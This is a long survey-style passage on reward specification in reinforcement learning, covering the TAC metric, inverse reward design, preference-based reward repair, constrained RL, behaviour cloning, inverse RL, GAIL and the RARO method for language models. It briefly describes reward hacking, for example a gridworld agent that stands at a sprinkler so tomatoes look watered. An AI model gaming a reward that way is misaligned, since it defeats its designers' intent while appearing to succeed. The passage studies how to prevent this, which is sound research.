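In a 2025 study, participants used TAC only to choose between two finished reward functions for a small tabular task. Muslimani and colleagues say the metric showed promise there, but they wanted a more realistic test. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them. Whenever participants changed a weight, they saw the new return of each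 clip, and six of the 11 also saw the TAC.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained SAC agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs when the designer had seen the TAC and in 20% when the designer had not. The TAC group also rated the work as 30% less demanding, although they changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The difference in landings was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The group without TAC had five members, with a mean success rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Allowing for rounding, this is possible only if one person's reward worked every time and the other four never did. A second reward that always worked would have doubled the group's mean. Both groups did much worse than Lunar Lander's standard reward, which led to a landing on the pad every time.

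Since people needed so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also chose the weights automatically, by maximising a smooth approximation of TAC over all 148 pairs. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from participants who had used TAC.

TAC still requires recorded trajectories, which can be expensive or unsafe to collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) builds a reward without them. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess a plausible range for each quantity's total over a trajectory. A program draws random totals from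 these ranges and treats each set as an imagined trajectory. A judge compares two of these at a time, and the program fits the reward's weights to the judge's answers. To ask fewer questions, the program picks pairs that the rewards consistent with earlier answers would rank differently.

In one test, the judge was a language model that had read a description of the goals. On an insulin-dosing task, the resulting rewards averaged a TAC of 0.85 against a hidden reference reward, while rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description averaged 0.27. On a traffic task, the two approaches were about equal for one reference reward, and direct writing did better for another.

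Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train any policies on these rewards or have people judge the imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. A high TAC also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because TAC, like the rankings in Booth and colleagues' experiments, gives the order of two bad trajectories as much weight as the order of the two best.

### Treating the reward as evidence

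A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may not give sensible values in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises walking on grass. Then the robot meets lava, which the designer never thought about. If the reward gives lava no penalty, the robot will walk straight through it.

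Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, and φ(v) the average feature totals of a robot that follows them in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the designer is more likely to write a v that leads to good behaviour in training:

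P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v)).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each candidate w after seeing v:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(u)) over every reward u that the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate w could look likely just because it gives high returns to all behaviour.

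The training environment has no lava, so every φ(u) has a lava total of zero. The weight on lava then has no effect on exp(β w·φ(v)) or Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the weight on lava, though it does learn something about the weight on grass.

The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it samples −5, 0 and 5 as plausible weights for lava. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximised the average return would cross the lava as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot value each square by the worst of the sampled weights, so it values lava at −5 and goes round it.

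They tested this on random grid maps that were 5% lava and counted how many runs entered it. When the robot had a feature that identified lava, the method reliably kept it out. The method also worked in a test meant to represent reward hacking, where two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, and one reported it as a target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped when the designer had based the reward directly on those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended only on the labels. The method looks for a reward that is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which a label-based reward is not. This made it harder to find weights that explained the robot's behaviour in training, and the method also had to estimate how uncertain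 those weights were. The researchers chose the rewards for all these tests themselves, so the results don't show how well the formula describes real designers' mistakes.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method is most useful for rewards that are valid in training but invalid elsewhere, like the Hungry Thirsty rewards that worked only in the easier layouts. If a reward is already invalid in training, φ(v) describes the wrong behaviour. An agent that applied the formula to a reward for drinking all day would treat that reward as evidence that the designer wanted it to drink.

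Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't study what happens if the designer has tuned the reward to a quirk of the learning algorithm, but their formula implies that some tuning of this kind does no harm. Their φ(v) comes from a model of the robot as a nearly optimal planner. The small hunger penalty that helped Q-learning explore hardly changes what such a planner does, so it hardly changes the inference.

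The bird that couldn't remember where it had looked for worms is a harder case. Its best reward gave novelty much more weight than worms. A planner would eat far more worms with the plain reward, so the model predicts that a designer who wanted worms would write the plain one. Seeing the novelty reward would therefore make it seem less likely that the designer wanted worms. This is backwards, because the bird itself ate far more worms with the novelty reward. The inference would be correct if φ(v) described the behaviour that the designer's own algorithm learns. But calculating Z(w) would then require training that algorithm on many possible rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already found planning for each reward to be a bottleneck.

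### Learning a correction from preferences

A person who can recognise bad behaviour can help to correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a correction g, which a neural network computes for each step. Their method also needs a reference policy, such as one copied from a few demonstrations. It repeats these steps:

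1. Train a policy on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. Have a person compare trajectories from this policy with trajectories from the reference policy.
3. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons so far.

Many corrections would fit the same answers. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B and the reward ranks them the other way round, the network could raise A or lower B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that most written rewards go wrong by paying too much for something, so they favour lowering B. They minimise

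L + λ₁ × (average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs that the written reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g(A)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly),

where A is the preferred trajectory in each pair and g(A) is the total correction along it. L is the usual loss for learning from preferences, which is small when the corrected reward gives preferred trajectories higher returns. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The λ₂ term discourages raising the preferred trajectory.

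Suppose an agent chooses once among four options, which the written reward values at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy always takes the last option. The agent picks the first, but the person prefers the last, so the correction lowers the first option's reward below the last's. The agent now picks the second option. If that is the best option, one comparison was enough to repair the reward. But if the third option is best and the person still prefers the second to the last, the repair stops too early. The written reward already ranks the second option above the last, so comparing them leads to no further correction.

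Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' problems (traffic, pandemic and blood glucose) and on a gridworld in which the agent waters tomatoes. In the gridworld, the agent can get the faulty reward by standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered. They simulated the person's preferences from the true reward and trained all the policies with PPO.

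After two corrections, the method produced better policies than every alternative in three of the environments and tied with one alternative in traffic. Learning a whole reward from preferences, one of the alternatives, failed in the tomato environment. After 1,800 preferences, the learned function rewarded the agent whenever it entered a tomato square, so the agent kept returning to the same tomato. A comparison with nine runs per method confirmed the advantage in every environment except traffic, where the difference wasn't significant.

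The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one, but it did worse with a random reward, so it depends on the designer's reward being at least partly right. It also needs many comparisons. Each round used 361 for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. Few people would be willing to compare pandemic policies that many times, and real answers may contain more mistakes than the simulated ones. In the tomato world, performance fell when the researchers added enough noise that a comparison the simulated person had answered correctly 90% of the time was answered correctly only 75% of the time.

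### Replacing weights with constraints

Some requirements are easier to state as limits than as amounts of reward. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a video game character to reach a goal. The character also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

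They first tried the usual approach of subtracting a weighted penalty whenever the agent breaks a requirement. They tested seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and many also reached the goal reliably. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and did well on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid or longer training might have produced some that worked, but few designers can train even 343 agents.

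The alternative is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its main return J(π) while the rate Cₖ(π) at which it breaks each requirement k stays at or below a limit dₖ. For the lava, dₖ is 0.01. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − Σₖ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ),

and adjusts the weights λₖ as it goes. If the agent spends 5% of its time in lava, the weight on lava rises. Once the rate falls below 1%, the weight falls again and the agent can concentrate on the goal. The designer chooses only the rates, which have an obvious meaning.

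The weights can keep growing when a requirement takes a long time to meet. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by giving an agent a requirement it could not meet, which was never to touch the ground. The weight rose until training collapsed. They fixed this by making all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1. But with five requirements at once, the main reward got so little weight that the agent met all five and never learned to reach the goal. They then added a requirement that the agent succeed in 99% of episodes, and let that requirement's weight also apply to the main reward. The agent then met all the requirements and reached the goal. The approach also worked with four side requirements on a much larger map, although training took up to 50 million steps.

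Constraints remove errors in the weights, which caused many of the bad driving rewards. They don't help with a requirement that the designer forgot or defined wrongly. If a program counts only lava squares but the designer meant all dangerous ground, the agent can meet the limit and still behave badly. An average rate can also hide the worst cases, since an agent that spends one whole episode in a hundred standing in lava stays within a 1% limit.

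### When the algorithm changes

All four approaches deal with misspecified rewards, but none of the experiments tested whether a reward still worked after a change of algorithm. TAC can't detect overfitting to an algorithm, because it depends only on how the reward ranks trajectories. A high TAC is therefore evidence that a reward is valid, but not that a particular algorithm can learn from it. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the TAC unchanged but can stop A2C from learning.

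Repairing a reward from preferences may even fit it to one algorithm, because the person sees only the faults that the algorithm has found. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested part of this by training new PPO policies on the repaired rewards with other random seeds, and these policies did well. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the glucose policies eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training for the same number of steps as in the repair, which implies that the glucose reward depends on the length of training. An algorithm that explores more than PPO might find the remaining faults sooner. Designers could look for these faults by including trajectories from several algorithms in the comparisons.

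Constraints come closest to dealing with overfitting. A designer who moves from SAC to PPO would normally keep penalty weights that suited SAC. With constraints, the designer keeps the required rates instead, and PPO finds its own weights during training. The main reward could still be overfit, since Roy and colleagues included in it a shaping reward for progress towards the goal. They trained only with SAC, so nobody has shown that another algorithm would meet the same limits.

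## Learning from demonstrations instead of a written reward

All four repairs start from a written reward, or at least from quantities that somebody has thought to measure. A person who can already do the job can record demonstrations of good performance, and a program can learn from these in place of a written reward.

### The argument for demonstrations

People can often do a task well without being able to score it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, a slight preference for one lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could write down the weights for these factors. They could name the goal in English as "personal happiness", but a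 learning algorithm needs it as a function of the states. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what anyone is optimising when riding a bicycle, which a person can do without having an answer.

Demonstrations are meant to prevent misspecification, so that nobody has to remember every aim in advance or decide how many points a collision is worth. A recording of good driving reflects every trade-off the driver made, including ones the driver never thought about. For example, a driver who dislikes being thrown about brakes gently, and the recording includes that braking even if nobody listed comfort as an aim.

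Recorded demonstrations avoid the overfitting seen in engineered rewards because people don't tune them to make one algorithm succeed. Abbeel and Ng say that engineers often tweak a reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want. This ties the reward to the algorithm they were running. A driver, by contrast, drives the same way whether PPO or SAC will later learn from the recording, and nobody re-records the drive because a training run failed. This reasoning applies only to the recording, not to the method that turns it into a policy, which has its own settings.

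The case for learning from demonstrations is weaker when the reward already measures something real. Parr doubts that learning from observed behaviour makes sense in finance, where the costs and rewards are actual sums of money.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method treats each recorded step as an example for supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Given n recordings of H steps each, training looks for the policy π that minimises

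Σᵢ Σₕ log(1 / π(aᵢₕ | xᵢₕ)),

where xᵢₕ is the state at step h of recording i and aᵢₕ is the action the demonstrator took there. A policy that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to this loss, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. The engineer reduces the loss by gradient descent and then runs the policy. There is no reward, and the agent doesn't act in the environment until training is over. For language models, the same procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.

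*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for this loss. If the demonstrator's own policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and D is the Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the learned policy and the demonstrator's. This distance is zero when both produce every trajectory with the same probability. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the bound on D² is about 0.037. The length of the recordings doesn't appear in it.

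Ho and Ermon (2016) are less optimistic in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where they say that cloning tends to work only with a lot of data because small errors compound. The two views are compatible, since the bound becomes small only when there are many recordings relative to the number of candidate policies, and a large neural network can represent a vast number of them.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

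Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated actions, whereas cloning only copies them. Abbeel and Ng take the inverse approach because reinforcement learning already treats the reward as the most compact and transferable description of a task. On a motorway, for example, the traffic is different every time, so repeating a recorded trajectory would fail, but the reasons for changing lane stay the same.

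Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition. Let R list the reward for each state, let P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrated action, and let Pₐ hold those under some other action a. The demonstrated policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

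(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of returns that the demonstrated policy gets from each state. The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

Suppose a person in a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let the reward per step be k in the kitchen and h in the hall, with discount factor γ. The return is k/(1 − γ) starting from the kitchen and h + γk/(1 − γ) starting from the hall, a difference of k − h. Any reward with k at least as large as h is consistent with the behaviour, including one that is zero in both rooms.

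Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as the central difficulty. Among the possible rewards, they look for one that makes the demonstrated action much better than the next best while keeping the rewards small. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the preference for a large gap alone gives a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. They wanted large gaps to separate the demonstrated policy from other policies. Such gaps also help neural networks learn, so the inferred reward may be easier to use.

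### Why matching feature counts is enough

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy the demonstrator's performance without identifying the reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w·φ(s), with each feature between 0 and 1. For driving, a feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. The expected feature counts of a policy are the discounted totals

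μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

Since the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return of the policy is w·μ(π).

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's counts, and suppose that a learner's counts are within ε of them, so that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε. The difference between the two returns is

w·μ(π) − w·μ_E = w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. If the weights have length at most 1, then

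|w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The learner therefore loses at most ε, and this holds for every such w at once, so nobody has to know which one is the demonstrator's. (Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute weights add up to at most 1, which implies a length of at most 1.)

For example, take one feature for driving in the right-hand lane and one for being in a collision. Suppose the demonstrator's counts are (60, 1) and the learner's are (57, 5). The difference is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so ε = 5.

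| Weights on lane and collision | Demonstrator's return | Learner's return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | 35.2 | 30.2 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 48.6 | 48.6 | 0 |

The loss reaches 5 only when the weights point in exactly the direction in which the two drivers differ.

The bound is absolute, so the relative difference can still be large. Someone who cares only about collisions loses 4, which is within the bound, but the learner spends five times as long in collisions as the demonstrator. A designer who worries about rare, serious events needs a much smaller ε. The bound also limits improvement, because a learner that matches the counts can't do more than ε better than the demonstrator.

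### Abbeel and Ng's loop

To bring the counts close, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and training on it:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, calculate its counts and return to step 2.

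When the loop stops, at least one of the policies found performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights. The designer can test the policies and pick one, or the agent can choose among them at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring the average counts within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, and that the number of iterations grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee covers only the agent's behaviour, and they stress that the final weights needn't match the demonstrator's.

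If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error in any state. The designer still has to list the features, so this method removes the problem of choosing weights but only part of the problem of omissions.

They first tested the loop on a grid of 128 × 128 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Each move failed 30% of the time. The loop approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer recordings than three methods that copied the actions directly. The test favoured the loop because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features the loop used. One of the copying methods also acted at random in any square the demonstrator hadn't visited, whereas a neural network would have generalised from similar squares.

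One of the researchers then demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, some deliberately dangerous. The car went faster than all other traffic and could only steer. After 30 iterations for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. For four of the styles, the table gives the share of time in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

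| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Stay off-road, return to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two demonstrations contain the same share of collisions, but the loop gave collisions a large positive weight in one case and almost none in the other. For the driver who crashed because they were indifferent to collisions, it put nearly all the weight on lanes. This is good evidence that a demonstration can contain information about trade-offs that nobody wrote down. The weights may still be wrong, since the theory doesn't guarantee them and there was no true reward to compare them with.

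One two-minute recording per style is also far less than the theory asks for. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recordings are enough for k features. With two features, ε = 5, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,000. The formula has to cover the worst case, and the driving results suggest that it can be very pessimistic.

### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

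Many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature counts, and real people aren't perfectly consistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by choosing the most random distribution over paths that still matches the counts. When actions have certain results, it gives each path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z,

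where f_ζ is the path's total of each feature, θ holds the reward weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a better path is exponentially more likely than a worse one. To fit the weights, the program repeatedly changes θ in the direction

(demonstrators' average feature counts) − (feature counts the model expects).

Suppose drivers can take a motorway or a local road, and 80% take the motorway. If the only feature is using the motorway and its weight starts at 0, the model predicts that 50% will take it. This is too low by 0.3, so training raises the weight to log 4, or about 1.39, where the model also predicts 80%. A method that assumed drivers were optimal could sensibly explain the other 20% only by treating the two roads as equally good.

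Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described the road network with over 300,000 states and 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The model had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
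|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Earlier margin-based method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Travel time is the reward most people would write first, and it already predicts most of the distance taxi drivers travel. The inferred reward added other penalties, including 1.4 seconds for each separate stretch of road, which discourages routes made of many short streets. The test measures how well the model predicts taxi drivers' routes, and passengers might want different ones.

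A later version, maximum causal entropy, measures the randomness of the actions given the states, which suits environments that are themselves random. Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

### Adversarial imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because many of its algorithms must solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they change the reward. Ho and Ermon questioned whether computing the reward is necessary when the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator.

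Ho and Ermon's "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" describes behaviour by its occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), the discounted count of how often a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's return is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward. The paper proves that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and then training on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. How the method restricts or penalises possible rewards determines how closeness is measured. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a special case that compares the two measures only through the chosen features. With no restriction or penalty, the policy must match the demonstrator exactly, which is useless with a small set of recordings because it would forbid every action that isn't in them.

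Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, measures closeness with a classifier. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, sets out the objective as

min over π, max over D, of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where the first average is over the policy's own steps and the second over the demonstrator's. D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the policy. Each round of training has three parts:

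1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it gives higher values to those steps and lower values to the demonstrator's.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward.

For the last part, Ho and Ermon used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a forerunner of PPO, and added a bonus for randomness.

The best possible classifier gives D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π is the policy's measure and ρ_E is the demonstrator's. If the policy brakes hard in some state three times as often as the demonstrator, D is 0.75 and the reward for braking hard is 0.29. If it brakes gently there a third as often as the demonstrator, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, so the policy shifts towards gentle braking. Once the two measures agree, D is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns a reward of 0.69.

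Ho and Ermon report that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin in simulated control tasks with varying amounts of data. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that it doesn't recover a reward function, so it isn't fully a form of inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL gives the designer a policy, but its classifier can't be used to train another agent, because it always outputs 0.5 once the policy matches the demonstrations.

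Abbeel and Ng's loop already contained the idea of a contest. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 as training a classifier to separate the demonstrator from every policy so far, and the reinforcement learning step as searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the demonstrator. GAIL replaces the weighted features with a neural network and updates the policy in small steps instead of solving for the best one. Roy's thesis includes a variant, adversarial soft advantage fitting, that omits the policy optimisation step. This matters for overfitting because it removes one of the algorithms to which a designer might have to tune the rest of the method.

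### Language models that learn from expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the adversarial approach to train language models to reason about questions whose answers no program can check. Expert answers to such questions are plentiful but seldom include the reasoning behind them. This makes cloning difficult, because the probability that a model gives the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many chains to add up. The method instead infers a reward for the final answer and leaves the model to find its own reasoning.

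The method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees this answer and the expert's, unlabelled, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, and the critic gets 1 if it picks the expert's. Both get an intermediate reward for a tie. GRPO trains both roles together, and the critic also trains on answers from earlier in training so that it can still recognise the policy's old mistakes.

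Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that had to choose between them would be guessing, which would make the policy's reward noisy. Letting the critic declare a tie solves this problem. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, choosing an answer gives it a higher expected reward only when it is more than 55% confident.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to combine four whole numbers to make 24. The other two tasks used a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and for poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and the win rate for poetry, all in per cent.

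| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Cloning the expert's answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Preferring the expert's answer to the model's own | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer more probable | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from a checking program | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between cloning and training with a checking program on Countdown, and just under two thirds on DeepMath. On Countdown, the RARO model also learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high, which the cloned model didn't do. The RARO model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the cloned model's stayed at 40.7%.

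The mathematics results are weaker evidence about tasks without a checker than they seem. When a problem has a single right answer, a critic that sees both answers can check whether they agree, so the expert's answer partly serves as an answer key. Qwen2.5 is also the model family in which random rewards raised mathematics scores, and Cai and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards. This is a smaller worry on Countdown, where another form of reinforcement learning left the model at 2.2%. Poetry is a better test because it has no checker. RARO's poems beat the expert's about four times as often as cloning's did, but they still lost most comparisons, and the judge was another language model.

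On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO's advantage over cloning depended on both its store of earlier answers and the critic's reasoning. RARO scored 41.3% and cloning 35.7%, but RARO fell to 35.4% without the store and to 35.9% without the reasoning. Moderate changes to the rewards for ties made little difference, with validation scores between 40.2% and 42.0%.

### Demonstrations or preferences

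Preferences are the main alternative to demonstrations for a designer who doesn't want to write a reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preferences are much easier to give. A person who can't do a backflip can still tell which of two simulated robots did it better. Demonstrations require someone who performs the task well, and the learner then struggles to do better than that person. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A driver who is comfortable following other cars closely may want a robot taxi to keep its distance, so a recording of that person's driving would teach it the wrong habit.

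They also object that demonstrations generally can't identify the reward. In the kitchen example, any k at least as large as h fits the person's behavior. A designer who wants the same performance in the same environment can still rely on matching, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require identifying the reward. But a designer who wants to train a better agent, or to use the reward in a different house, needs information that the recordings don't contain.

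One argument for demonstrations is that they may cost less to collect than comparisons. Cai and colleagues call human preferences slow and expensive to collect, whereas expert answers to many questions already exist, for example as highly rated posts on Stack Exchange. A single comparison shows only that one trajectory is better than another. Abbeel and Ng recorded 1,200 states from two minutes of driving, although successive states are far from independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round to repair rewards, but on different tasks, so these figures don't show which source is cheaper. New demonstrations by a surgeon or a pilot could also cost more than thousands of comparisons by less skilled people.

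Demonstrations and preferences also differ in what they cover. Demonstrations contain the states a competent person reaches, and usually few of the mistakes a half-trained agent makes. Preferences can cover those mistakes because people can compare the agent's own trajectories. But these comparisons, like reward repairs, depend on which faults the learning algorithm finds, while demonstrations recorded beforehand do not.

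Demonstrations and human feedback work well in sequence. Kaufmann and colleagues describe systems that first train an agent by behaviour cloning and then refine it with human feedback, which also keeps it from overfitting the demonstrations. The demonstrations then only need to make the agent roughly competent, and people can compare reasonable attempts instead of the attempts of an agent that can hardly move.

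## How demonstrations bring the same problems back

A recording of a good driver reflects trade-offs that nobody wrote down, but a program still has to infer them from the driver's actions. If it gets them wrong, the agent it trains can be as misdirected as one trained on a badly written reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits the recording of the person who always goes to the kitchen. As The Gradient points out, it fits any other recording just as well, because every policy is optimal under it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even when the program has perfect information about the optimal behaviour, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

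Some of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of multiplying by a positive number, adding potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Suppose a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 2 for the first room and 0 for the second, so observing behaviour in that building can't distinguish them. In a building where the door always leads to the second room, the reward that treats both rooms equally still gives 1, while the other gives 0.

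*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a failure of this kind in a small gridworld, where a network was trained to predict the environment's true reward on the steps of an expert policy. This is easier than inferring a reward from actions alone. The network's output closely matched the true reward on those steps. In a changed version of the gridworld, however, the learned reward would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

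### Guessing how the demonstrator chooses

An inferred reward also depends on an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate list three common assumptions: that the demonstrator acts optimally, chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. They add that real human behaviour is far more complicated than any of these.

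Even a wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person can take 3 points now or collect 10 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the person takes the 3. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later prize is worth at most 3/0.81, or about 3.7. An agent trained on that estimate would choose a prize of 5 over the prize of 10 even if both were one step away.

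*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of models is not robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. These results don't show how often such problems occur with real recordings.

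*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the person's way of choosing can't be inferred from the same recordings alone. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward can then explain every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

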